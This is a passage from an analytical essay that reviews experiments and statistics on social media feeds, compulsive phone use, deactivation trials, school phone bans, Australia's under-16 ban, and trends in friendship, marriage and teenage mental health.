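Stray and colleagues say their rankings had small and sometimes positive effects on engagement, and conclude that business considerations don't rule out healthier feeds. The losses look small in minutes because participants spent little time on these sites in the tracked browser, about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook and 1.8 on Reddit. Facebook lost nearly 7% of that time and Reddit 11%, while X gained 11%. The sleep-reminder researchers considered a 2% rise in total use unusually large for such a slight change to the feed. By that standard, a manager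 at Facebook would notice a 7% fall.

Time spent is only a rough guide to what a company would lose, though. The extension left adverts where they were, and the researchers didn't measure revenue. YouTube lost a fifth of its views in 2012 but ended up with a measure that suited both viewers and advertisers better. Some changes may cause no measurable loss. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving posts with anti-democratic attitudes down the feed had no detectable effect on engagement, and Facebook's notes about the angry reaction suggest the same. A platform that has never looked for such changes could probably find a few.

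Switching off engagement ranking altogether reduces platform use more than adjusting it does. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms, and their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not measurably change.

Changing what a recommender optimises can also leave users worse off. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024), Robert Donnelly, Ayush Kanodia and Ilya Morozov studied a randomised experiment at a large online retailer. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings searched more and bought more than those who saw a standard list of bestsellers. Using a model of shoppers' tastes, the researchers estimated that personalisation also made them better off. Shopping is a favourable case for personalisation, because people usually arrive wanting something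 and have to pay for what they choose. But the experiment shows that more engagement can mean better service, and that a reform that only made recommendations worse would reduce use without helping anyone.

So far, these experiments have found that making feeds less hostile sometimes reduces engagement only a little. No ranking tested here has been shown to make people's lives go better, so we don't yet know how much engagement a platform would lose by doing that. For compulsive users, some loss may be unavoidable. If a woman watches for 1.8 hours a day and wishes she watched for one, a feed that served her well would lose 44% of her viewing time, however well engineers designed it.

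## Whether heavy use is compulsive, and what happens when people stop

Many people say they use their phones too much, but they can say so without giving anything up. Economists look for stronger evidence by paying people to cut down or offering them a way to lock themselves out.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) treats addiction as a combination of habit and failed self-control. Use is habit-forming if using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Self-control fails when she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. Someone who plays the piano every evening may be glad of the habit, while someone who eats too much cake at every wedding lacks self-control but attends weddings too rarely to form a habit. A person with both a habit and poor self-control is worse off, because each lapse makes the next one more likely.

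### A bonus and a lock

In 2020 the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use. The group cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, the group still used the apps less than the control group did, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three.

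We would expect this persistence from a habit. If people had also learned that they liked their evenings better without the apps, the effect should have lasted, but it faded within weeks.

The researchers announced the bonus three weeks in advance. Anyone who took the habit into account would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants hardly did so, even though they knew enough about the habit to predict correctly that their use would stay lower after the bonus ended.

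A second randomly assigned group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits strict enough to stop them at times and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for it, since they could close the app themselves.

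From these results, Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the effect of the lock, because they expect the habit to weaken further over time. A rough calculation shows how. Each minute that the bonus group gave up led to a saving of about 0.34 minutes in the next three weeks (19/56) and 0.21 in the three after that (12/56). If the saving keeps shrinking at this rate, the lock's long-run effect is:

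22 × [1 + 0.34/(1 − 0.63)] ≈ 42 minutes a day

The researchers' full model gives 48, so the 31% is partly a projection. It depends on the habit fading at a steady rate and on the lock having completely removed the self-control problem. If the lock removed only part of the problem, the true share could be higher. However, the surveys guided people through setting their limits, and a lock buried in a settings menu would probably reduce use less.

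The average hides large differences between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a later paper for policymakers, report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also warn that short videos have spread widely since the experiment. The apps they studied didn't include TikTok but did include web browsers, which people also use for practical tasks such as checking train times.

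### Whether to call it addiction

Psychologists usually measure addiction with questionnaires. For their own survey, the economists adapted questions from two of these, covering signs such as withdrawal, relapse and conflict with other parts of life. In the survey, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one sign of moderate addiction, and 41% at least one sign of more severe addiction.

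These percentages depend heavily on which questions count and how many a person must answer yes to. More than 70% of participants usually checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which by itself accounts for most of the 84%. If a questionnaire has ten questions and each applies to 15% of people, independently of the others, 80% will answer yes to at least one. The figure Szalavitz cites, that 15% of North Americans meet criteria for social media addiction, also depends on these choices. The question closest to compulsive use is whether people try to cut down and fail.

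The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Some psychologists nevertheless find the concept useful. The 2017 paper *Social Networking Sites and Addiction* argues that people can become addicted to Instagram and other sites as well as Facebook, which most of the early research had studied.

Researchers at the California Institute of Technology and UCLA concluded from two studies that frequent Instagram users overestimate how addicted they are, and that most excessive use is a habit. The first study recruited 380 American adults who used Instagram, according to Nautilus' *You may not need to slow your scroll*. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) reports the researchers' view that users' belief that they are addicted makes self-control harder and increases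 guilt. The researchers suspect that news coverage encourages this belief.

These findings are compatible with the economists' 31% figure, since people can have trouble cutting back without being clinically addicted. Allcott's participants also slightly underestimated their future use, by about six minutes a day, so people can exaggerate how serious their condition is and still expect to use less than they will.

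Whether heavy use is called an addiction matters in practice if people who think they are addicted stop trying to cut down. The lock helped people who believed they could change their behaviour with a little assistance.

### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

People may use an app more than they want to without being less happy for it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people feel better when they stop. The researchers asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Among the 61% who asked for less than $102, they paid a random group to deactivate and kept the rest as a control group.

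Deactivation freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People reported spending more time watching television alone, but also more time with friends and family, and said they didn't switch to other social media. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. They also knew less about current events. About 80% said the break had been good for them, and several weeks later the deactivation group was still using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

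Even so, they valued Facebook highly. The median user wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks, and spending four weeks without it reduced the amount people wanted for another four by at most 14%. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether the survey answers or these amounts better measure people's welfare.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, conducted around the 2020 presidential election. The researchers worked with Meta, which had no power to block the results. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27% of each sample were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others were offered $25 to stay off for the first week only, so both groups knew they were taking part in a study of deactivation.

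People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 SD on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for one week. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 SD, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Averaged over both platforms, the effect is equivalent to about four in every hundred people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, psychological interventions such as therapy or mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average.

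The table compares these results with those of the bonus and the lock.

| Trial | People | Reduction | Wellbeing (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | Off for 4 weeks | +0.09 |
| Bonus, 2020 | About 2,000, shared with the lock | 39% less use for 3 weeks | +0.09 |
| Lock, 2020 | As above | About 17% less use for 6 weeks | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | Off for 6 weeks rather than 1 | +0.06 |
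| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | Off for 6 weeks rather than 1 | +0.04 (not significant after adjustment) |

In the bonus group, most of the gain came from better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

The 2020 deactivation study also tracked some participants' phone use. Those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it there. The Instagram trial therefore compares using Instagram with using other apps. If TikTok and YouTube affect people in much the same way as Instagram, switching to them would make little difference to mood, even if all three did harm.

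Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), while the gains from leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so other teams need to repeat them. The pattern for young women fits public concern about Instagram. But if harm simply increased with time spent, heavy users should have gained more than lighter users, and the researchers detected no such difference.

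### Two weeks without internet on the phone

Switching to another app is harder when the phone has no internet connection. *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that recruited 467 people to use an app that blocked mobile internet for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. Average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 after the block ended.

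The measured benefit was much larger than in the deactivation studies. Castelo and colleagues report an effect size of 0.56 for the improvement in depressive symptoms, and note that this is more than antidepressants typically achieve.

But that number is on a different scale. It divides the average change by the spread of people's changes, while the figures in the table divide it by the spread of people's scores. If r is the correlation between scores before and after, the conversion is:

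effect in ordinary SD = 0.56 × √(2(1 − r))

If the correlation were 0.8, for illustration, 0.56 would become 0.35. The comparison with antidepressants is also generous, because drug trials subtract the improvement in patients who take a placebo, while a before-and-after change includes any improvement that would have happened anyway.

According to the McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, 57% of participants installed the blocker and only a quarter of all participants completed the two weeks. Pamela Ferdinand's summary of the trial notes that those who kept it on for at least ten days had better mental health before the study began than the others. The people most likely to benefit from a block may therefore be the least able to tolerate one.

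Using a smartphone less may work better than giving it up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others used them for an hour less each day. Four months later, the second group had larger and more stable improvements in life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Participants reported their own phone use, though, and people are bad at estimating it.

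### Why reviews of the trials disagree

Researchers who pool the trials reach different conclusions. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) found no effect on either outcome. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 analysis of 27 experiments also found none. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, objected that Ferguson had not examined how long the interventions lasted, and their reanalysis of the same studies found benefits. The objection is sensible, because a day without Instagram may only annoy people, and averaging it with a month could hide a real improvement.

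Most trials are also too small to detect an effect like the one in the 2020 election study. *The effects of social media restriction* (2025) covers 32 articles with 5,544 participants, or about 173 per article. By the usual formula, a trial that divides 173 people into two equal groups needs an effect of at least 0.43 SD to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is seven times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020, so a null result from such a trial is weak evidence that stopping has no effect. Small trials that do find a statistically significant effect tend to overestimate it, because only large estimates reach significance. Allcott and his 2020 team looked at seven earlier experiments in which people stopped for at least a week and calculated a weighted average effect of 0.11 SD, nearly twice their own figure for Facebook.

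In a well-known 2018 study, students felt less lonely after limiting their social media use, but attempts to repeat it have been discouraging. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026) reports that young adults struggled to keep to the limits, and that those who cut back didn't improve more than people who carried on as usual.

Larger samples don't remove the bias that comes from participants' expectations. Participants always know whether they have stopped, and many will have read that stopping is good for them. When the whole effect amounts to four people in a hundred moving one step up a five-point scale, a few people reporting improvement because they expect it could produce much of the effect. Paying the control group to stop for one week reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

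Volunteers also differ from other users. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook trial, and fewer than 1% completed it. People unwilling to leave Facebook for $25 a week never entered the experiment. They may be the compulsive users who would gain most from stopping, or people with good reasons to stay, such as a support group for a rare illness.

Trials of a few weeks may also be too short. They would underestimate the benefit of quitting if people are restless at first and need months to join a choir or renew a friendship, and overestimate it if the gain comes mostly from the novelty of a break.

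### Quitting alone and quitting together

Participants in these trials left a platform that their friends were still using. The students in Bursztyn's study wanted money to leave on their own, but many would have paid to have everyone leave together.

An invented example shows how both answers can be rational. Suppose we measure a student's well-being in dollars and set it at $0 if nobody at her college uses TikTok. If everyone uses it, she is at −$10 because it takes up her evenings. If everyone else uses it and she doesn't, she is at −$60 because she misses the jokes and the invitations. She would want $50 to quit alone but would pay $10 for all of them to quit. An economist who asked only about quitting alone would conclude that TikTok was worth $50 to her, even though she would be $10 better off if nobody at her college used it.

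Allcott and colleagues (2026) report this reversal in their overall results. Users seem to benefit from social media when researchers consider each one separately, but the benefit becomes a loss once the calculation includes the harm to people who stay off. This could help explain why people in the 2018 experiment felt better without Facebook and still wanted $100 to leave it. It also suggests that trials of individual quitting may miss much of what a group would gain by leaving together.

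The prices measure what students expect of a college without TikTok, not how they would feel after a year there. They may have underestimated what they would lose. A gay teenager in a small town might lose more if everyone left than if he left alone for a month, because after a month alone he could come back to the people he talks to online.

Some American parents have found a small-scale way out of this trap. Families who sign the "Wait Until 8th" pledge promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. More than 145,000 families have joined since 2017. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school year have signed, so each child has others to play with. This is roughly how Cowen expects teenagers to escape the bad parts of social media.

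### Phones in schools

Schools can impose a break on everyone at once. By May 2026, at least 37 American states and Washington, D.C. had restricted students' phones, most of them since the start of 2025. Louisiana bans students from carrying a phone at any time during the school day, while California and New York leave the details to each district.

According to Allcott and colleagues, a growing number of studies provide evidence that school phone restrictions can improve students' wellbeing, academic performance or both. Most of these studies rely on schools having changed their rules at different times, rather than assigning bans at random. A school that bans phones may also have a new head teacher who is strict about homework, which makes the two effects hard to separate. A ban also covers only school hours, so students could make up for lost scrolling in the evening. Better concentration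 in class is therefore a more likely benefit than an end to compulsive use.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia has gone further, requiring platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, YouTube, Facebook and X to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts since 10 December 2025. The law does not punish children or parents. Companies face penalties of up to A$109.2 million, according to Safe on Social's *We Banned Social Media From Our Children* (2026), a statement by a campaigner who supports the law.

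Platforms quickly removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but many children had more than one or opened another. The online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 10- to 15-year-olds just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) gives the second sample as 803 children. Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026) and Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* report the main changes:

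| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children using messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Among children who still had an account, roughly one in two reported never having faced an age check. A separate University of Newcastle study of 408 people aged 12 to 17, published in The BMJ, found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms three months after the law began, mostly through their own accounts. The researchers found insufficient evidence of a substantial early effect.

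The rise in messaging could be good if children are writing to friends instead of watching strangers, though their parents now know less about what they do online. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, which some fear they will turn to.

None of these figures measures wellbeing, and at this level of compliance an effect would be almost impossible to detect. Use fell by 4.4 percentage points, so even if every child who stopped gained 0.11 SD, the most that any group gained from leaving Instagram in the American trial, the average across all children would rise by only 0.005 SD. Detecting that reliably would require more than 600,000 children in each of two groups. The law may have other benefits, since a child who watches YouTube without an account probably gets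 a less personalised feed. But it can't free children from the collective trap while four in five of them still use the platforms.

In September 2026 the Australian Parliament passed tougher enforcement rules for the country's under-16 social media ban. The High Court is due to hear challenges to the ban in November. One of the witnesses is Noah Jones, who was 15 when the ban took effect and calls social media "the modern town square", according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*. France's top court has blocked a social media ban for children under 15.

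Some critics oppose stricter enforcement. Michal Luria and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, writing with the Cornell researcher danah boyd, argue that tougher age checks would make more people hand over identity documents and drive young users to less moderated parts of the internet. They would rather governments restrict addictive design and data collection. Such restrictions would also cover adults, including the 13% of Allcott's participants who lost more than 100 minutes a day to poor self-control. eSafety plans to follow more than 4,000 children and families for two years.

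## Friendship, marriage and mental health: the trends and their causes

If phones and feeds isolate people as much as pessimists expect, the damage should show up in national statistics as well as in trials lasting a few weeks. Pessimists usually point to Americans spending less time with friends, falling marriage rates in many countries, and a rise in teenage depression during the 2010s. These trends began at different times, so they may not have a single cause. For comparison, Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and roughly half of American adults owned a smartphone by 2013.

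### Fewer days with other people

Americans aged 15 and over averaged 35 minutes of socialising a day in 2025, down from 41 minutes in 2015, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Summary* (2026). The figures come from people's accounts of what they did the day before. Socialising here means mainly face-to-face conversation and social events, including time with relatives, but not dinner with a friend, which counts as eating.

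The share of people who socialised on a given day fell from 38% in 2015 to 30% in 2025. Dividing the average minutes by these shares gives about 108 minutes per person who socialised in 2015 (41/0.38) and 117 in 2025 (35/0.30). People therefore socialised on fewer days, but for at least as long when they did. We would expect this if a pleasant alternative at home made each friend slightly less willing to go out, but remote work or more expensive restaurants could have the same effect.

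Twenty years ago, Americans spent an average of 45 minutes a day socialising, according to *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026). The average has since fallen by ten minutes, four of them by 2015, when smartphones had been common for only a few years. The age pattern fits the pessimists' account better than this timing does, because the steepest fall was among people aged 15 to 24, from an hour a day to 35 minutes.

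The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on loneliness reported a steeper fall in time spent with friends, from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020. But 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, when seeing friends was often against the rules, so it is a poor end point for a trend.

Screen use could have replaced the lost socialising time. Between 2015 and 2025, average time spent on games and leisure computing rose by 12 minutes a day, twice the fall in socialising. But these averages don't show whether the people who socialised less were the same people who spent more time on games and computers, and the category includes board games as well as video games and social media. Television still takes up half of all leisure time.

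The decline extends beyond the United States. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024. How often people met socially fell most among millennial women and Generation Z (people born from about 1997). People everywhere also became more likely to say that they were less socially active than others their age. If everyone judged this accurately, the average answer would barely change, since people can't all fall behind one another. Some must have come to overestimate how much others go out, as they might after looking at photographs of other people's parties.

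### How many friends people say they have

Surveys that count friends are less reliable than surveys that measure how people spend their time. In 2021 the Survey Center on American Life, part of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reported that 12% of Americans had no close friends, compared with 3% in a 1990 Gallup poll. Gallup interviewed people by telephone, while the Center used an online form. People find it easier to admit in an online form that they have no friends than to tell a stranger on the telephone, so part of the increase may come from the change of method.

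American sociologists had already been misled in this way. In the General Social Survey, the share of respondents with nobody to discuss important matters with rose from about one in ten in 1985 to about one in four in 2004. Claude Fischer argued in 2009 that this rise was probably an artefact. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin later traced much of it to a few interviewers who recorded implausibly many people as having no confidants, perhaps because each name added questions to the interview.

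Other recent surveys give lower figures for friendlessness. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 8% of American adults had no close friends. The American Friendship Project, run by communication researchers, found that fewer than 3% had no friends at all. Most of its participants were content with the number of friends they had, but many wanted more time with them. These findings are compatible with a decline in time spent with friends, because someone can keep the same four friends for 20 years and see them half as often.

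I know of no convincing causal estimate for the number of friends.

 

There is some causal evidence that being online reduces time with friends. People paid to leave Facebook in 2018 said they spent more time with friends and family, and a study in Spain, described below, found that fast internet reduced socialising. Neither result shows how much of the American decline is due to screens. Haidt also blames parents for supervising children so closely that they have little chance to meet on their own, which would have reduced time with friends even without phones.

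### Marriage

Marriage has been in decline for much longer. National statistics offices publish the number of marriages each year per 1,000 people:

| | Earlier rate | 2007 | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10.6 (1980) | 7.3 | 6.1 (2023) |
| Japan | 10.4 (1972) | 5.7 | 4.0 (2024) |
| South Korea | 9.4 (1996) | 7.0 | 4.4 (2024) |

Nearly three-quarters of the American and Japanese declines in marriage, and about half of the South Korean one, had happened by 2007, when the iPhone appeared. In England and Wales the number of marriages fell from about 426,000 in 1972 to 235,000 in 2007 and 224,000 in 2023. Because the population grew, the marriage rate fell somewhat more than the number of marriages, but most of the drop still came before smartphones.

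Crude rates like these fall when a population ages, even if young people behave as their parents did. People also marry later. The median age at which American women first marry rose from about 21 in 1970 to between 28 and 29 in 2024. Longer education, women's higher earnings, expensive housing and the acceptance of unmarried couples living together probably all contributed, and they all predate feeds.

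The timing of China's decline in marriage fits the pessimists' view better. Couples there registered about 13.5 million marriages in 2013 and 6.1 million in 2024, as smartphones spread. But births had fallen steeply in the 1990s, so China also had far fewer people in their twenties. South Korea, where almost every young adult has a smartphone, recorded about 15% more marriages in 2024 than in 2023. Weddings delayed by the pandemic and a slightly larger generation reaching its early thirties may partly explain that rise.

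Living with a partner matters more for isolation than being married. Pew estimates that the share of American adults with neither a spouse nor a live-in partner fell from 44% in 2019 to 42% in 2023. The fall is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if increasingly absorbing feeds were keeping people single.

The best-known causal study also points the other way. In 2015 the economist Andriana Bellou reported that the spread of broadband across the United States had raised marriage rates among white Americans in their twenties. One obvious reason is that the internet helps people meet. Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated that about 39% of the heterosexual couples who got together in 2017 had met online, many of them through dating apps, which are recommender systems too. Bellou's data end before smartphones and modern feeds, so they don't show how apps like TikTok affect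 courtship. But any explanation that blames screens for the long decline in marriage has to account for the fact that the decline began decades before them.

### Teenagers' sadness rose, then fell

The mental-health trend fits the arrival of phones much better. Every two years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveys high-school students and asks whether, in the past year, they felt so sad or hopeless almost every day for at least two weeks that they stopped some of their usual activities. The answers below come from Education Week's *CDC's Latest Youth Behavior Report Offers a Narrower Look at Teen Health* (2026) and Langreo's *Teen Mental Health Is Improving, CDC Finds* (2026). The 2011 figure is calculated from Education Week (2023), which reported that the 2021 level was 50% higher.

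| 2011 | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 30% | 31.5% | 37% | 42% | 40% | 33% |

In the decade before 2011 the share stayed between about 26% and 29%, so the later rise was a real change. Haidt told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that depression, anxiety and self-harm all turned upward within a year of 2012 (Mounk, in *Jonathan Haidt on The Anxious Generation*). The turn is less sharp in this survey. Sadness rose by two points in the four years after 2011, the period when most teenagers got their first smartphone, and by more than five points between 2017 and 2019. A harm that builds up over years could explain the delay, but so could another cause that arrived later.

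The pandemic can't have started the rise, though it probably added to it. Since 2021 the trend has reversed. The share of students who had seriously considered suicide fell from 22% to 14% in four years. In a different survey, which asks about the symptoms of major depression, the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year also fell, by more than 25% between 2021 and 2024, according to RAND's *Adolescent Depression Trend Reversed as Share Receiving Treatment Increased* (2026). That survey changed its methods in 2021, so the new level can't be compared with 2019's.

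Observers disagree about how much of this improvement is recovery from the pandemic. John Malloy of AASA, the school superintendents' association, told Langreo that the improvement would be much smaller without the COVID years. Jean Twenge, the San Diego State University psychologist who first argued that smartphones had caused the rise, notes in PhillyVoice's *The mental health of high school students continues to improve* (2026) that the latest figures are lower than those for 2019, and calls the change "a more longstanding trend in improvement". Both have a point, since 33% is below the 2019 figure but above the 2017 one. The CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) still lists sadness among the measures that worsened between 2015 and 2025.

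The improvement counts against a simple version of the pessimists' case, because teenagers used social media about as often as before. The share of students using it at least once an hour was 37% in 2023 and 36% in 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Teen Mental Health Shows Improvement But Many Still Struggle, CDC Report Reveals* (2026). American school phone bans can't explain much of the fall in depression up to 2024 either, as most of them came later. Similarly, Thinkable Review's *The Kids Are All Right Online*, an opinion article against Australia's age limit, notes that young Australians' reported distress has dropped sharply since 2022, well before the limit took effect.

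More treatment is also an unlikely explanation. The share of depressed American teenagers who received treatment rose from 41.8% to 52.2%, but the number of depressed teenagers fell. If that number fell by a quarter, the number treated fell by about 6% (0.75 × 52.2/41.8 = 0.94).

Social media may still be causing harm despite this evidence. Something else may have improved enough to outweigh the harm, or teenagers may have learned to handle their feeds better, as Cowen expects. But the recent figures do show that teenage depression can stop rising even while teenagers keep using social media.

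### Suicide and changes in diagnosis

Sceptics have long suspected that reported distress has risen partly because people are more willing to talk about it. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie studied hospitals in New Jersey and attributed much of the increase in suicide-related visits by teenagers to wider screening and a change in how hospitals coded the visits.

Such changes affect suicide figures less. Among Americans aged 10 to 24, suicides rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021, according to the CDC, so more changed than the words people use for distress. But this rise started around 2007, before most teenagers had smartphones, and Haidt acknowledges that suicide turned upward earlier than his other measures. Suicide among American adults had also been increasing since about 2000. And among 15- to 19-year-olds, the rate was about 11 per 100,000 during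 an earlier peak in 1990, before Instagram existed, which is close to the 2017 rate.

### Why only some countries?

Young people's wellbeing has not declined everywhere they use social media heavily, as we would expect if social media were the cause. Helliwell and his co-editors compare people's current ratings of their lives with those from 2006 to 2010. Young people's ratings fell, both absolutely and relative to adults', only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In regions with about 90% of the world's population, the young now rate their lives higher than they did, or have gained relative to people over 25. Young people in Latin America use social media heavily and have high wellbeing.

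Pessimists can reply that social media does more damage where young people are less embedded in families and religious communities, and the data are consistent with that. In a 2022 survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries, Western European girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost a point lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, than those who used it for less than an hour. The gap was about half as large for girls elsewhere and close to zero for boys outside Western Europe. But Helliwell and colleagues conclude that these differences are too small to explain the large drops in the affected countries.

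The averages also don't show that the heaviest users were more likely than light users both to rate their lives a perfect 10 and to rate them 4 or below. Seven hours of use a day may be a very different experience for a popular girl who runs the group chat than for one who reads it without posting.

Rival explanations also have trouble accounting for the pattern across countries. The psychologist Peter Gray, once a close ally of Haidt, blames the higher-stakes tests that came with the Common Core, a set of American school standards introduced in 2010. O'Brien (2026) objects in *Two psychologists are at war over children and phones* that other countries with very different schools have had a youth mental-health crisis too. School may still matter in another way. For girls in the UK and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those who feel they belong at school and those who don't is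 four times the gap between light and heavy users of social media. This too is a correlation, and being miserable may make a girl feel that she doesn't belong.

### Facebook comes to college

To find out whether social media makes a whole community less happy, researchers need places where it arrived at different times for reasons unrelated to mental health. American colleges met this condition because Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other colleges in batches until September 2006, when anyone could join.

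Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a student health survey to compare changes in students' distress. Suppose distress rises by 0.10 SD at a college that has just got Facebook, and by 0.02 SD over the same months at one that hasn't (invented figures). Both colleges experienced the same news and economy, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the difference, 0.08 SD. This works if distress would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both colleges. In the semesters before Facebook arrived, distress at the colleges studied had in fact followed similar trends.

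Based on about 360,000 survey responses, poor mental health increased by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.065 either way. That is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, and is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness. In that group, diagnoses and antidepressant use also rose.

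The researchers think the cause was social comparison. Students suffered more if they lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, and so might feel left out when they saw others' photographs. After Facebook arrived, students also believed that their peers drank more. The researchers found no significant evidence that time lost to the internet was the cause.

The study estimated that Facebook raised the share of students who had been severely depressed in the past year by about 3 percentage points. That share rose by about 12 points between 2000 and 2019, so Facebook could account for roughly 24% of the increase. This assumes that students' use of Facebook and its effect on them stayed the same after 2005, and that the harm does not accumulate. The first two assumptions are doubtful because students have since largely abandoned Facebook for other apps. If the third is wrong,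 24% would be an underestimate, and the study found signs that the harm did grow with longer exposure.

The number is best read as an illustration that social media could explain a noticeable part of the trend while leaving most of it unexplained. It also applies only to college students. A 12-year-old may be more easily hurt, or may be protected by parents who take the phone away at night.

### Faster internet

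Economists have used the same method to study the spread of fast internet. In *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (2022), Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger made use of the fact that optical fibre reached some Spanish provinces earlier than others between 2007 and 2019. They compared fibre use with hospital records for 15- to 19-year-olds. As fibre spread, diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders rose among girls but not among boys. Surveys suggest this happened because teenagers with fast internet, especially girls, used it more addictively and spent less time sleeping, doing homework and seeing family and friends.

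This result is the closest thing to direct evidence for the chain that pessimists describe, from compulsive use through displacement to illness. Hospital admissions are also a more reliable measure of illness than survey answers, which can reflect a bad mood that day. But admissions capture only severe cases, so the result doesn't show what happened to the ordinary teenager.

In Italy, researchers who matched hospital records with the arrival of broadband in each town also found more diagnoses, particularly among people who got broadband at a younger age, according to Columbia Business School. Haidt and Rausch, in their chapter of the *World Happiness Report*, list these two studies with others from Germany, England and the United States that had similar results. They found one exception, an American study of the years 2000 to 2008 in which broadband improved wellbeing, apparently by creating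 jobs. Results from outside the rich world may be less uniform. Colombo, Failache and Querejeta's *High-Speed Internet and Socioemotional Wellbeing in Uruguayan Youth* found that a fibre programme that ran from 2011 to 2018 had mixed effects on mental health.

### Haidt, Odgers and the size of a correlation

Researchers disagree most about the much larger body of evidence that compares heavy and light users. In 2024 Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature*. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and had found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She argued that where use and depression were linked over time, this was because young people who already had problems used the platforms more, or differently.

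Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't show this, and they point to newer ones that follow the same children for years. In a large American study, increases in social media use came before increases in depression, and another analysis of the same children found that earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use. A separate study found that screen time and such problems each predicted the other.

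Haidt and Rausch seem to have the stronger argument about the direction of the link. But the order of events doesn't show what caused the depression. If a girl's parents separate, the separation may lead her to spend more time on her phone in March and become depressed in June, without her phone use contributing to the depression.

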